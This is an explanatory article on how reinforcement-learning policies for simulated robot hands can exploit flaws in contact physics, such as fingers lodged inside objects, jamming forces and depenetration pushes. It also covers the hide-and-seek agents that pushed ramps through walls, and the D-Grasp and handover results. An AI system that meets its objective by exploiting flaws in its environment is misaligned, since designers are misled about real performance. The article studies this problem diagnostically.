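# Contact and interpenetration exploits in simulated dexterous in-hand manipulation

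## What is simulated in-hand manipulation, and what counts as a contact exploit?

In-hand manipulation means moving an object with the fingers of the hand that is holding it, as people do when they turn a key to fit a lock or work a pen into writing position. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 learning-based methods, calls a robot hand dexterous when it can change an object's pose (its position and orientation) without putting the object down. A plain grasp needs only fixed contacts, but reorienting an object requires contacts to break and form again while the hand still holds it. The equations of motion change form each time a finger touches or leaves the object.

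Many research groups therefore train a controller by trial and error inside a physics simulator, a program that calculates how bodies move and collide. Abuelsamen's survey includes 54 methods that train this way. But simulators calculate contact only approximately. A simulated finger can sink into a solid block, an error called interpenetration, or push harder than any real finger could. A controller trained for a high score may learn to rely on these errors and then fail on a physical hand.

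### A block on the palm

The usual test is in-hand reorientation, in which the fingers turn an object to a target orientation while it stays in the hand. The best-known version comes from Dactyl, a system that OpenAI built in 2018. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes the system in detail. Each attempt, or episode, starts with a block on the palm in a random orientation. The simulator applies 100 steps of random joint commands to vary the starting position, and discards the attempt if the block falls out during these steps. It then sets a target orientation. Once the block is within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the target, it sets a new one. The episode ends when the block has reached 50 targets in a row, when 8 simulated seconds pass without success on the current target, or when the block drops.

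The trained controller, called a policy, is a rule that turns observations into actions. Dactyl's policy observes the positions of the five fingertips and the block, and the rotation the block still needs to reach its target. It gets no touch signal. The physical hand has touch sensors in its fingertips, but the team left them out because their readings would have been difficult to model in the simulator.

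Every 80 milliseconds, the policy commands a change of angle for each of 20 controllable joints. The simulator then advances the world ten times, each time by an interval called a physics step. The policy never commands a contact force. The torque at a joint grows with the gap between the commanded angle and the actual one, so a finger that meets the block keeps pressing as long as its commanded position lies beyond the block's surface. Aiming a fingertip at a point inside the block is therefore an ordinary way to squeeze it and not a sign of cheating.

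OpenAI had published a simpler set of simulated hand tasks a few months earlier in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018). In that paper's block task, the block also starts on the palm, but the policy commands absolute joint positions and observes all the joint angles and velocities along with the block's motion.

Two robot hands recur in this work. The Shadow Dexterous Hand, which Dactyl used, is tendon-driven, is about the size of a typical man's hand, and has 20 motors for 24 movements, according to Shadow Robot's *Shadow Dexterous Hand Technical Specification* (2025). The Allegro Hand has four fingers and 16 independent torque-controlled joints, according to ROS's *Allegro Hand* page. It is the most common hand in Abuelsamen's survey, appearing in 35 of the 113 papers.

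The direction the palm faces also matters. *Robust In-Hand Manipulation via Priors in Reinforcement Learning and Mechanical Design* (2026) reports that most earlier methods were tested only with the hand facing up, where the palm carries much of the block's weight. When the hand faces down, the fingers have to carry all of it, so a false grip would presumably help the policy more.

### Reward, return and transfer

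Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error on a numerical score. After each action the simulator issues a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected return, which is the sum of rewards over the episode with later ones discounted:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1, usually close to 1. The reward at each step is typically a weighted sum of terms, r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, where each f measures something the designers care about and each w sets how much it counts. Dactyl's reward has three terms. The first is progress toward the target, dₜ − dₜ₊₁, where d is the angle between the block's current and target orientations. The second is a bonus for reaching the target, and the third is a drop penalty, a negative reward given when the block leaves the hand.

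A drop penalty is different from a fall reset, which ends the episode when the object leaves the hand. A project can use the reset without the penalty, but a policy that drops the object still loses whatever reward it would have collected in the rest of the episode, which may be a lot if it was doing well. Either rule encourages the policy to keep the object in the hand by whatever means the simulator permits.

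Sim-to-real transfer means running a policy trained in simulation on a physical robot. Simulation is attractive because it provides practice quickly. OpenAI said in its announcement of Dactyl that learning the task directly on a physical robot would have taken years of experience. But the simulator is wrong in many small ways. OpenAI singles out contact forces as notoriously hard to reproduce, and these matter because the robot can move the block only by touching it. Andrychowicz and colleagues list further mismatches. Their model turns the joints directly, whereas the real hand pulls on tendons, and it treats the fingertips as rigid, although the real ones deform.

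OpenAI used domain randomization, training the policy across many simulators with different friction, mass, delays and other properties. A policy that works in all of them is more likely to work in reality, which may resemble one more variation. But randomizing friction doesn't correct an error that all the simulators share. If a finger can sink into the block in every simulator, variation alone won't train the policy to avoid this.

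Dactyl's policies transferred to the physical hand with some loss of performance, but transfer remains unreliable. *ReDex* (2026), a method that uses human corrections to repair hand policies trained in simulation, starts from the observation that such policies often fail on hardware because of errors in contact timing and force regulation. These errors involve contact, but they don't show that the policies had exploited the simulator.

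### Three kinds of contact exploit

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour by AI systems, both welcome and unwelcome. It distinguishes two ways that a trained system can get a high score without behaving as its designers wanted. In some cases, the objective was badly specified, and the system did what it literally required. In others, the objective described the goal fairly, but the system met it by exploiting a flaw in the environment. Contact exploits are of the second kind, because an objective such as "turn the block to this orientation and don't drop it" describes the goal well.

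One of their cases comes from MuJoCo, the physics engine that Dactyl also used. OpenAI researchers had trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The hiding team found a contact exploit when it learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall, so the seekers could no longer use it. In the same project, the seekers learned to "surf" on top of boxes, because the agents could apply a force to themselves whether or not they stood on the ground. Box surfing was just as unphysical, but it falls outside the definition used here because the flaw lay in how the agents moved themselves, not in how the simulator treated contact.

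A contact exploit is behaviour that would earn less reward if an error in how the simulator handles contact were removed. In a simulated hand, it can take at least three forms.

**Overlap can hold or move the object.** One or more fingers sit partly inside the object, which stays up or turns as a result. Abuelsamen quotes an example from the appendix of D-Grasp, a project that trained a simulated hand to grasp objects from given reference poses. A reference pose with deep penetration can raise the success rate, because objects become "entangled within the hand mesh" and cannot fall.

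**An exploit can rely on forces no real finger could apply.** Shadow Robot rates its hand for 4 kilograms in a power grasp, in which the fingers wrap around the object. A simulated hand can exceed the real hand's limits if the model's motors are too strong or if the simulator miscalculates contact forces. According to Abuelsamen, Le Lidec and colleagues found that some common contact solvers add spurious jamming forces when many contacts hold an object at once, and that these forces disappear only when the object begins to slide. Jamming could help a simulated hand grip an object with hardly any visible overlap between the two.

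**Motion caused by the simulator's own corrections.** When two bodies overlap, many simulators push them apart, a correction called depenetration, and the push can add energy that has no physical source. The clearest documented case involves soft robots rather than a hand. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes how Cheney and colleagues evolved simulated soft robots to move across the ground. To save computation, their simulator took coarser time steps for bodies made of fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. With such coarse steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision, the correction threw them upward, and they vibrated across the floor using the added energy. The researchers stopped this by increasing damping at the ground, setting a minimum body size and changing the rule for the time step. In a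 hand, the equivalent would be a finger that sinks into the block so that the correction turns the block toward its target.

These forms can occur together, since a finger lodged in a block usually triggers a correction as well. They are still worth distinguishing because they show up in different measurements. Penetration depth, the distance one body reaches inside the other, would reveal a lodged finger but could miss a jammed grip.

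### When an error becomes an exploit

Overlap alone doesn't make a contact an exploit. Many simulators use soft contact, in which bodies may overlap slightly and a restoring force pushes them apart. Abuelsamen explains that in these models, the resting overlap depth at a contact is the load multiplied by the compliance someone chose for it. Every contact that bears a load therefore has some overlap. If overlap were enough, every successful grasp in such a simulator would count as an exploit.

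A trained policy exploits a contact error if its performance depends on that error. Let J(π, S) be the expected return of policy π in the simulator S that it was trained in, and let S* be the same simulator with one contact error removed. The policy exploits the error if J(π, S*) is clearly lower than J(π, S), and doesn't if the two are about the same. The policy must stay fixed during the comparison. A policy retrained in S* might learn a legitimate way to do the task, which would show that the task can be done without the error but not whether the original policy relied on it. In practice, it is seldom possible to remove one error without changing anything else in the simulator, so an actual test needs controls.

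Two hypothetical cases may help. In the first, a fingertip presses against the side of a block and sinks 1 millimetre into it. The restoring force pushes back, friction acts along the surface, and the block turns. If the contact were stiffer and the fingertip stopped at the surface, the finger could still supply the same push and friction, and the block would still turn. One could even regard the overlap as a crude stand-in for the squashing of a real rubber fingertip. In the second case, the fingertip is lodged well inside the block, which moves with the finger as though pinned to it. Without the overlap, nothing would hold the block, so it would drop and the return would fall.

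Depth doesn't really distinguish the two fingers. A grasp on a thin card might depend on a millimetre of overlap, while a finger could be deep inside a block that the palm would support anyway. There is also no natural threshold. Abuelsamen proposes that researchers report how often penetration exceeds 2 millimetres, but describes that figure as a simulator convention and notes that recorded human grasps in the GRAB dataset average 3.25 millimetres under the same kind of measurement. Those people were holding real objects, so the overlap must come from the recording and the fitted models. Depth is a reason to look more closely at a policy, but it doesn't establish whether the policy depends on the overlap.

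### Why the reward cannot tell the difference

Suppose that both fingers in the illustration turn the block through the same sequence of orientations and neither drops it. Under Dactyl's reward they earn exactly the same return. The progress term contains only the angle d between the block and its target. Ignoring the discount, its sum while one target is in force is

(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … + (dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) = d₀ − dₜ

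so the intermediate steps cancel and only the net turn remains. The bonus depends on the same angle, and the drop penalty on whether the block has left the hand. No term contains the position of a finger. The reward in the environments of Plappert and colleagues is blind in the same way: it is 0 when the block's pose is within tolerance of the target and −1 otherwise.

Dactyl's policy receives the positions of the fingertips and the block, from which one could often work out roughly whether a fingertip lies inside the block, but the reward doesn't use this information. The two ways of holding the block also may not receive equal reward for long. The designers added a penalty to discourage drops, so if fingers lodged inside the block drop it less often than fingers on its surface, they will get more reward on average and training will favour them.

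Later reward designs rarely account for contact. Abuelsamen reviewed the rewards of 21 in-hand reorientation methods, in both the papers and the released code, and found that three include some measure of hand-object contact and none includes a measure of interpenetration.

If the reward is the same for the two grips, an exploit is possible, but that doesn't mean any particular policy learned one. The main text of the Dactyl paper, for example, reports no finger passing through the block.

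## How can a simulated finger sink into a solid object?

A real fingertip stops at the surface of a block because atoms repel each other at close range. Simulated bodies have no atoms, and *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026) notes that practical contact models reproduce the effects of contact without modeling its microscopic mechanism. The simulator therefore has to calculate, many times a second, how hard to push the finger and the block apart. The finger sinks in when that push is too late or too weak.

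### One physics step

Each physics step has four stages: collision detection, the setting up of contact constraints, the solver and integration.

Collision detection computes the signed distance φ between the surfaces of any two shapes that might touch. This distance is positive when the shapes are apart, zero when they touch and negative when they overlap, in which case −φ is the penetration depth.

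The simulator then sets out the conditions that each contact must satisfy. For perfectly rigid bodies the main one is the Signorini condition, which Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, write in terms of speed:

0 ≤ f ⊥ (v − v*) ≥ 0

Here f is the force pushing the surfaces apart, v is the speed at which they separate, and v* is the lowest separation speed allowed, which is zero for surfaces that are just touching. The symbol ⊥ means that the product of f and (v − v*) must be zero. A contact can therefore push but never pull, and it stops pushing once the surfaces separate faster than v*. Coulomb's law limits the sideways friction force to μf, where μ is the friction coefficient.

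Next, a solver searches for forces that satisfy all the contacts together, because a force that pushes the block away from the thumb also pushes it into the fingers.

Integration turns the forces into motion. In the basic scheme that MuJoCo's documentation describes, the new velocity comes first and the new position follows from it:

vₜ₊ₕ = vₜ + h·aₜ

qₜ₊ₕ = qₜ + h·vₜ₊ₕ

where h is the length of the physics step, a is acceleration and q is position. The next step then starts from the new positions.

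The Signorini condition in this form restricts speeds, not positions, and the simulator checks positions only once per step, so it detects an overlap only after it has happened. Le Lidec and colleagues explain that simulators of this type can't avoid penetration errors unless they also project the bodies back to legal positions, which takes too much computation for most robotics. A common substitute is the Baumgarte correction, a form of depenetration that raises v* in proportion to the penetration depth, so that overlapping bodies must move apart during the next step.

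### Three ways for overlap to arise

Abuelsamen traces overlap to three stages of the physics step.

The simplest case is leftover approach speed. Suppose that a fingertip is still moving toward the inside of the block at 0.1 metres per second when the solver has finished, and that the physics step lasts 1/60 of a second. Integration then adds

0.1 m/s × 1/60 s ≈ 0.0017 m

or 1.7 millimetres of overlap in one step. At Dactyl's physics step of 8 milliseconds it would add 0.8 millimetres. A finger can keep its approach speed for an innocent reason: if it was just clear of the block when collision detection ran, there may have been no contact for the solver to act on. Some engines avoid this error by applying the constraint to the positions that bodies will have at the end of the step. Abuelsamen cites Dojo, a research simulator of this kind, which kept a humanoid robot's feet above the floor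 at every step length its developers tried. In a drop test with the same type of robot, MuJoCo let the feet overlap the floor by tens of millimetres.

Soft contact allows overlap by design, and the resting depth equals the load times the compliance. With a compliance of 0.2 millimetres per newton, for example, a contact sinks 1 millimetre under a load of 5 newtons and 2 millimetres under 10. A shorter time step wouldn't remove this overlap, because it is the depth at which the restoring force balances the load. A policy that learns to squeeze harder will therefore sink its fingers further, whether or not the extra depth helps it.

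The solver can also stop before it has found the right forces. Many engines use projected Gauss-Seidel, an algorithm that corrects the contacts one at a time, holding the forces at the others fixed. When a block is held between thumb and finger, correcting either contact disturbs the other. The errors shrink with repeated passes through the contacts, at a rate that depends on the problem. If each pass leaves half the error, about 6 per cent remains after four passes. If each pass leaves 95 per cent, 81 per cent remains after four, and a finger that was closing at 0.12 metres per second is still closing at nearly 0.1, the leftover speed in the example above.

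A shorter time step, a stiffer contact and more solver iterations each reduce a different part of the overlap. Abuelsamen found no measurement of which part is largest in a grasp. No paper in the survey reported how far a fingertip sinks into an object it is holding, which would be the most useful figure. Published depths for falling robots or small dropped shapes can't be used instead, because the loads and masses are too different.

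### MuJoCo's adjustable spring

MuJoCo uses soft contact throughout. According to MuJoCo's *Computation*, part of its official documentation, the engine doesn't permit perfectly hard contacts, although a user can make them hard enough for the difference not to show. For each contact it computes a reference acceleration, which acts as a stabilizer that drives the overlap back toward zero:

a_ref = −b·v − k·r

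Here r is the signed distance, negative when the bodies overlap, and v is its rate of change. The formula is that of a damped spring with stiffness k and damping b. MuJoCo doesn't apply this acceleration outright. For a single contact, the resulting acceleration is approximately

a = d·a_ref + (1 − d)·a_free

where a_free is the acceleration the bodies would have without the contact force, and d is a number between 0 and 1 called the impedance. When d is close to 1 the contact is firm, and when d is close to 0 it hardly exists.

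Users set these quantities through two parameters. The first, solref, normally holds a time constant T and a damping ratio ζ. The second, solimp, sets the impedance and how it changes with depth. If the impedance is constant, the conversion is

b = 2 / (d·T)  and  k = 1 / (d·T²·ζ²)

A contact at rest has no velocity and no acceleration. Putting zero for both in the two equations above gives the resting depth:

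depth = a_free·(1 − d)·T²·ζ²

MuJoCo's default values are T = 0.02 seconds and ζ = 1, according to Newton's *MuJoCo Integration*. With an impedance of 0.95, an object lying on a table under gravity sinks 9.81 × 0.05 × 0.0004 metres, or about 0.2 millimetres. Mass doesn't appear in this calculation, so a heavy object sinks no further than a light one.

A squeeze is different, because a given force accelerates a light object more. The formula then gives a depth equal to the load times a compliance of (1 − d)·T²·ζ²/m, where m is the effective mass at the contact. For a 50-gram block and a much heavier finger, the compliance is 0.4 millimetres per newton, so a 5-newton squeeze sinks the finger 2 millimetres into the block. With the same settings and squeeze, the finger would sink 0.2 millimetres into a 500-gram block. Fingers therefore sink most easily into light objects, which are typical of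 in-hand manipulation. These figures are approximate, since MuJoCo estimates the effective mass from the model's initial pose, and several contacts on one block affect each other.

By default, MuJoCo keeps T at no less than twice the physics step, because a stiffer spring could make the simulation unstable. When T is at that limit, doubling the step quadruples the resting depth.

MuJoCo's developers defend this softness by arguing that all real materials deform, and that robot parts meant to touch things are usually soft on purpose. Le Lidec and colleagues object to how the engine chooses the amount. They argue that compliance should be a property of the materials, whereas MuJoCo derives it from the inertia at the contact, mainly to make the equations easier to solve. Both points seem right, since some softness is realistic but the default parameters don't give the correct penetration depth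 for rubber.

The softness also affects friction. When Le Lidec and colleagues added compliance along the surface to a simulated four-legged robot's contacts with the floor, its feet oscillated sideways instead of staying still. In a hand, a similar error would let a held object creep out of the grip, making the task harder. MuJoCo offers an optional extra pass that recalculates friction without the softness, but its documentation describes this as an ad hoc correction that can make complicated contacts unstable.

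### PhysX and the speed of separation

Most of the later hand projects trained in Isaac Gym, a platform that NVIDIA built around its PhysX engine. *Isaac Gym*, by Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, describes running tens of thousands of copies of a scene at once on a single graphics processor (GPU), which computes the physics, observations and rewards. At that scale, every extra solver iteration adds substantial computation, so designers have a reason to keep the count low.

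Isaac Gym resolves contacts with PhysX's Temporal Gauss-Seidel solver, which according to Abuelsamen folds substeps into the solver's passes. An ordinary Gauss-Seidel solver keeps the bodies at their starting positions during all its passes, while the temporal version moves them a little between passes. With eight position iterations and a step of 1/120 of a second, each pass covers 1/960 of a second and uses updated gaps, so a later pass can respond to overlap left by an earlier one. But the solver doesn't rerun collision detection between passes, so it can't respond to a contact missing from the original list.

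PhysX has separate counts for position and velocity iterations. Position iterations act on both the overlap and the approach speed. Velocity iterations then adjust speeds without correcting the overlap further, so less of the corrective push remains as motion.

In PhysX, two distances control when a contact starts and where it settles. PhysX creates a contact when the distance between two shapes falls below the sum of their contact offsets. If that sum is positive, the solver can slow a finger before it reaches the surface, which reduces the late-detection error described above. The sum of their rest offsets sets the separation at which the shapes come to rest. At zero they just touch, and at a positive value they stop slightly apart. At a negative value they settle in overlap, so some penetration is intended.

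A further setting, the maximum depenetration velocity, caps the speed that the solver may give to overlapping bodies in order to separate them. Consider a finger that has got 10 millimetres into a block, with a physics step of 1/120 of a second. If the simulator tried to remove the whole overlap in one step, the two would have to separate at

0.010 m × 120 per second = 1.2 m/s

If the block took on all of that speed and moved straight up, it would rise about 7 centimetres, which may be enough to throw it out of the hand.

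If the cap is 0.1 metres per second, each step can remove at most 0.8 millimetres of overlap, so the finger needs at least 12 steps, or a tenth of a second, to get out. With a cap of 0.01 metres per second it needs a full second, and a policy that acts every 80 milliseconds, as Dactyl's does, would choose about 12 actions in that time with its finger still inside the block. If the remaining approach speed adds overlap as fast as the capped correction removes it, the finger may never come out. Lowering the cap therefore makes it easier to hold an object by overlap but harder to throw one. These calculations don't show that any trained policy has done either.

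### The shapes that collide and the shapes on screen

The problems described so far come from how the simulator handles an overlap it has detected. The shapes it tests for collision may also differ from the ones shown in a video.

MuJoCo draws a mesh as the user supplied it, including any dents and holes. For ordinary mesh collisions, it replaces the mesh with its convex hull, the shape a rubber sheet would form if stretched tightly around it. A mug therefore collides as if it were solid, and a fingertip reaching into it stops in mid-air at the opening. To avoid this, the user has to build the mug from several convex pieces. Some engines also support collision against signed-distance fields, which can represent hollow shapes directly.

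If the designer covers a finger with a few collision capsules that are slimmer than the drawn finger, the drawn surface can pass into the drawn block before the capsules touch anything. A viewer would see interpenetration, but the solver would have no overlap to correct. If the collision shapes are fatter than the drawn ones, they can overlap while the picture shows a clean contact or even a gap.

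A video frame that shows a finger inside an object doesn't establish that the contact solver failed, because the drawn meshes can differ from the collision shapes. For the same reason, a depth measured between the drawn meshes may differ from the depth the simulator used to compute the contact forces. A convex block largely avoids this mismatch because its convex hull is the block itself, but the fingers holding it may still have collision shapes that differ from their drawn meshes.

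A fast body can also pass right through a thin one, because the simulator checks positions only at intervals and the two may not overlap at any check. MuJoCo has an option that sweeps bodies along their paths and adds contacts for collisions it predicts within the step. In ordinary reorientation, passing through is a lesser concern than sinking in, because a fingertip would have to move implausibly fast to cross a block in a single step, though it might matter for an object as thin as a card.

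### Why a grasp is a hard case

A walking robot makes and breaks a few contacts with ground that doesn't move. Abuelsamen points out that a hand holds an object at many points at once and for a long time, with the contacts close to the boundary between sticking and slipping. The object is also much lighter than the hand. Each of these differences makes the contact forces harder for the solver to compute.

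A large difference in mass slows Gauss-Seidel solvers. Le Lidec and colleagues tested this by stacking a 1,000-kilogram cube on a one-gram cube. The solvers that treat contacts one at a time had not converged when they reached their limit of 10,000 iterations, and the cubes moved unrealistically. Three methods that solve all the contacts together handled the stack. No hand is a million times heavier than its object, but the Gauss-Seidel solver improved as the two masses got closer, so the difficulty varies with the mass ratio. MuJoCo's documentation also warns that Gauss-Seidel tends to converge slowly when masses are very unequal. MuJoCo's default solver uses Newton's method, which usually needs about five iterations and rarely more than 20, so it is less likely to stop with an unfinished solution, although its contacts are still soft.

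Having many contacts creates a different problem, because more than one set of forces can produce the same motion. If five fingertips touch a block, each force has three components, which makes 15 unknowns, but the block's motion supplies only six equations. The fingers' motion supplies more, but in many grasps there still aren't enough to determine every force. For example, if two fingers on one face of a block pull sideways in opposite directions with equal strength, the pulls cancel and the block stays still however strong they are.

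These self-cancelling pulls are the jamming forces mentioned earlier. Le Lidec and colleagues produced them by pulling a simulated cube along a plane with a slowly growing force. Before the cube slid, the solvers that handle one contact at a time produced friction forces at its corners that stretched it without moving it. Once the cube slid, these forces vanished with the Gauss-Seidel solver but persisted with the contact model from RaiSim, a simulator popular for legged robots. Solvers that handled all the contacts together seemed to avoid jamming forces, though the team had no proof that they always would.

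These forces cancel, so they leave the motion unchanged, as Le Lidec and colleagues note. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a hand could exploit them to grip an object more firmly. They do distort any reading of contact force, so a policy that observes contact forces, or a reward that includes them, would be using partly fictitious values. A solver that stops early could still leave forces that don't cancel, and those would affect the grip, but this experiment didn't isolate that case.

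Le Lidec and colleagues also describe force at a distance. MuJoCo and Drake, another robotics simulator, relax the rigid contact conditions so that the solver faces a convex problem, a kind with a well-behaved optimum. When a contact slides, the relaxed condition requires the surfaces to move apart at μ times the sliding speed, even while they push on each other. The result is a small gap across which the contact still transmits force:

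gap = h·μ·(sliding speed)

With a time step of 8 milliseconds, a friction coefficient of 1 and a sliding speed of 0.1 metres per second, the gap is 0.8 millimetres. In simulation, a cube sliding on a plane under this model bounced slightly and lost energy at the wrong rate. The error shrinks as the time step gets shorter and disappears when the contact sticks. MuJoCo's developers accept that the effect is undesirable but consider it numerically small, and argue that a soft object pushed sideways should rise a little anyway. For hand policies, this means a finger can push on a block without touching it, so the same engine can produce both overlaps and gaps.

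Le Lidec and colleagues tested how much such errors change the outcome of a task, but only on a four-legged robot. The choice of contact model hardly affected the robot's speed on flat ground with good grip, but results differed between models on bumpy, slippery ground. They used an Allegro Hand only to time the solvers as a ball dropped into it. They also ran their own versions of the published algorithms instead of the simulators that people download, which makes the comparison of methods fairer but tests the products less directly.

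The closest thing to a direct test on a grasp is from 2015, when Erez, Tassa and Todorov ran the same model in several physics engines for *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*. The model was an arm and hand with 35 joints, based on the Shadow Hand, and springs set to a clenched fist held its fingers closed around a capsule. The team swung the arm about and looked for the longest physics step at which the capsule was still in the hand at the end. That step was 16 milliseconds in MuJoCo, 2 in PhysX, 1/4 in ODE and 1/32 in Bullet. The longest is 512 times the shortest, but each figure is rough because the team tried only steps that differed by factors of two.

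The ranking calls for caution, partly because all three researchers were MuJoCo developers, as they state in the paper. MuJoCo's built-in joint springs also calculated damping more stably than the ones the team wrote for Bullet and ODE, so part of the gap may come from the fingers rather than the contacts. The models used only spheres and capsules, and the team left open whether someone could tune the other engines to do better. The test left out Havok, a fifth engine, because the team couldn't get it to control the finger joints. PhysX has also changed a great deal since 2015, and the ranking is weak evidence about current versions.

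Every engine tested held the capsule when the time step was short enough, which is the more durable result. Erez and colleagues remark that with longer steps an engine is in effect simulating different physics. In their test, that change caused the object to be dropped. A policy in training would instead adjust its grip to the physics it gets, so a grip learned at one step length may depend on that length.

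### A simulator's name no longer settles its physics

When OpenAI trained Dactyl in MuJoCo, an informed reader could tell roughly which contact model it used from the simulator's name. That inference is now harder to make. Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's successor to Isaac Gym, originally ran on PhysX 5. Abuelsamen reports that Isaac Lab's robot-hand demonstration now also offers MuJoCo Warp, a version of MuJoCo for NVIDIA's GPUs, through a newer engine called Newton. Two papers could therefore report training in Isaac Lab when one used PhysX's capped correction and the other used MuJoCo's damped spring.

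Newton is a collection of solvers. According to its documentation, one of them wraps MuJoCo Warp, and many Newton properties translate into MuJoCo's terms differently or not at all. A contact's stiffness and damping are converted to a solref pair, but if either number is zero or negative, MuJoCo's defaults apply. Another solver moves overlapping bodies directly to corrected positions, and the same stiffness and damping may produce a different penetration depth there.

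Even versions of MuJoCo differ. MuJoCo Warp keeps the solref and solimp parameters but, Abuelsamen notes, lacks the older Gauss-Seidel solver and the extra friction pass. Genesis, a separate simulator, has adopted much the same spring as MuJoCo. Its *Rigid constraint model* gives a reference acceleration of the same form, −b times the rate of violation minus k times the violation. MuJoCo and Genesis may therefore resemble each other more closely than two runs of Isaac Lab do.

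GPU engines have another source of error, unrelated to the contact model. They often reserve memory for contacts before the simulation starts. Isaac Sim's *Solver Transitioning*, a guide to moving tasks onto Newton, warns that the simulator may miss some contacts if the space reserved for each environment's constraints is too small. A missed contact exerts no force, so a finger could pass into the block. Simulations of a hand closed around an object would be among the first to run out of space, because they need many contacts at once.

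Abuelsamen asks authors to report the physics backend and solver along with the framework's name. To judge how far a finger could sink, a reader would also need the physics step, solver iterations, compliance or offsets, depenetration cap and collision shapes. Papers seldom give all of these. According to Abuelsamen, Isaac Lab's own paper doesn't state a physics step or solver iteration count for any task.

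## What evidence is there that hand policies profit from overlap?

The most direct evidence would be the comparison described earlier, in which a trained policy scores clearly lower once the contact error is removed. No one seems to have published this comparison for a robot hand, so the available evidence is less direct. The closest result comes from a simulated handover.

### A handover that counted clipped objects as successes

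Abuelsamen describes an experiment by Frau-Alfaro and colleagues in which one robot hand takes an object from another. Only the receiving hand learns. The giver is a scripted arm with an Allegro Hand that holds the object still for the whole episode. With a short prism as the object, the "Total Success" rate was 94 per cent over 100 episodes.

That total includes episodes labelled "Indetermination", in which the simulator failed to resolve the collisions and the prism clipped through the giver's hand. A trained policy controlled the receiving hand, and these episodes counted in its favour. If the giver's fingers never open, the receiver has to pull the prism out of a closed grip, and a prism that slides through the fingers meets less resistance than a real one would.

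The size of the effect is unknown because Abuelsamen doesn't say how many episodes involved clipping. If ten did, 84 clean successes would remain. The success rate would then be 84 per cent if the clipped episodes count as failures, or 93 per cent (84 out of 90) if they are excluded. It is also unclear whether the policy had learned to cause the clipping or only benefited when it happened. The experiment didn't test the handover on a physical robot.

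### Objects entangled in the hand

*D-Grasp* (Christen, Kocabas and colleagues, 2021) trained a simulated human hand to pick up objects and carry them to target poses. The paper gives the clearest description of overlap holding an object up, though its task isn't in-hand reorientation. Each attempt uses a single reference pose of a hand gripping the object, which was recorded with motion capture, generated by a program, or estimated from images.

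The team first tested the references on their own, without any learning. They placed the object in the hand in the reference pose, set a joint controller to hold that pose, and ran the physics. A grasp succeeded if the object stayed in the hand for five seconds with no table beneath it. In another version, an optimization step first adjusted the pose to correct small gaps and overlaps. For each finger part that should touch the object, it moved a keypoint to the nearest point on the object's surface.

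The table gives success rates, and the volume of the hand inside the object, for motion-capture references that the policy hadn't trained on.

| Object | Reference pose as captured | Reference pose after adjustment | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 objects | 35%, 4.4 cm³ | 50%, 9.7 cm³ | 63%, 1.8 cm³ |
| Bleach bottle | 40%, 10.4 cm³ | 80%, 15.4 cm³ | 60%, 2.1 cm³ |
| Bowl | 50%, 5.8 cm³ | 100%, 13.4 cm³ | 50%, 1.6 cm³ |
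| Soup can | 50%, 3.3 cm³ | 25%, 7.6 cm³ | 25%, 1.0 cm³ |
| Power drill | 100%, 8.3 cm³ | 83%, 15.0 cm³ | 67%, 2.7 cm³ |

The adjustment was meant to clean up the references, but it roughly doubled the overlap. This may be because the keypoints were joint centres, which lie beneath the skin, so moving them to the object's surface would push the skin into the object.

In their appendix, Christen and colleagues cite the adjusted grasps on the bleach bottle and the bowl as examples of the entanglement mentioned earlier. They advise readers to always consider the success rate alongside the other measures. The overlaps were large. Fifteen cubic centimetres is roughly the volume of a whole adult finger, or about that of a cylinder 1.6 centimetres across and 7.5 long.

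More overlap didn't reliably help, though. The adjustment increased overlap for all 20 objects, but success rose for 12, stayed the same for five and fell for three. The figures for single objects also come from very few grasps. The bleach bottle's rates are all multiples of 20 per cent, which suggests five attempts and a rise from two successes to four. On the larger set of training references, the bottle's overlap rose from 8.3 to 15.6 cubic centimetres and its success rate stayed at 61 per cent. The bowl's success rate also rose on the larger set, from 41 to 62 per cent.

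Part of the gain may come from squeezing harder. As with Dactyl's fingertips, aiming a finger at a point inside the object squeezes it, so a deeper reference pose commands a harder squeeze. That could hold more objects even if no finger were lodged in them. The overlap figures can't separate squeezing from entanglement because they appear to describe the reference poses, not the positions of the fingers during the five-second test.

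These hands also weren't controlled by a learned policy. They started with their fingers already inside the object, whereas a policy that starts outside has to get past the contact solver first. The trained policy started each attempt away from the object and finished with much less overlap than the references and a higher average success rate. It succeeded with the bowl only half the time, while the adjusted references never dropped it, so the policy evidently hadn't learned to get the bowl entangled. The result shows that overlap can hold an object in a simulator, but it doesn't show a policy exploiting that overlap.

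### Why D-Grasp reports both zero overlap and 1.8 cubic centimetres

Christen and colleagues report that the trained policy has zero interpenetration when they evaluate it in the simulator. The table's figure of 1.8 cubic centimetres comes from a separate measurement on different shapes.

The simulator, RaiSim, used simplified collision shapes, which made training about ten times faster. A cylinder replaced a soup can, complex objects kept only some of their vertices, and simple solids replaced the parts of the hand. To measure overlap, the team placed the original hand mesh and the full-resolution object mesh in the pose from the end of the grasping phase and, without running any physics, calculated how much of the hand lay inside the object.

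Detailed meshes can overlap where the simplified shapes only touch, so the trained policy's 1.8 cubic centimetres could come entirely from the change of meshes. Abuelsamen similarly objects that the published figure describes geometry the simulator never used. The zero is also hard to interpret, because Christen and colleagues give it without a depth or a tolerance, and it can't rule out brief overlap between the fingers and the object at other moments.

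### A hand that could reach through the table

In the same paper, a trained policy probably did benefit from passing through the table. The team had deliberately allowed it to do so.

With motion-capture references, the policy rarely picked up thin objects. On the training set, it succeeded with the scissors 11 per cent of the time and with a large marker 5 per cent of the time. The generated references did not account for the table's position, and some would have required the hand to come from underneath. For those, Christen and colleagues switched off collisions between the hand and the table. The policy then succeeded with the scissors 85 per cent of the time and with the marker 55 per cent of the time.

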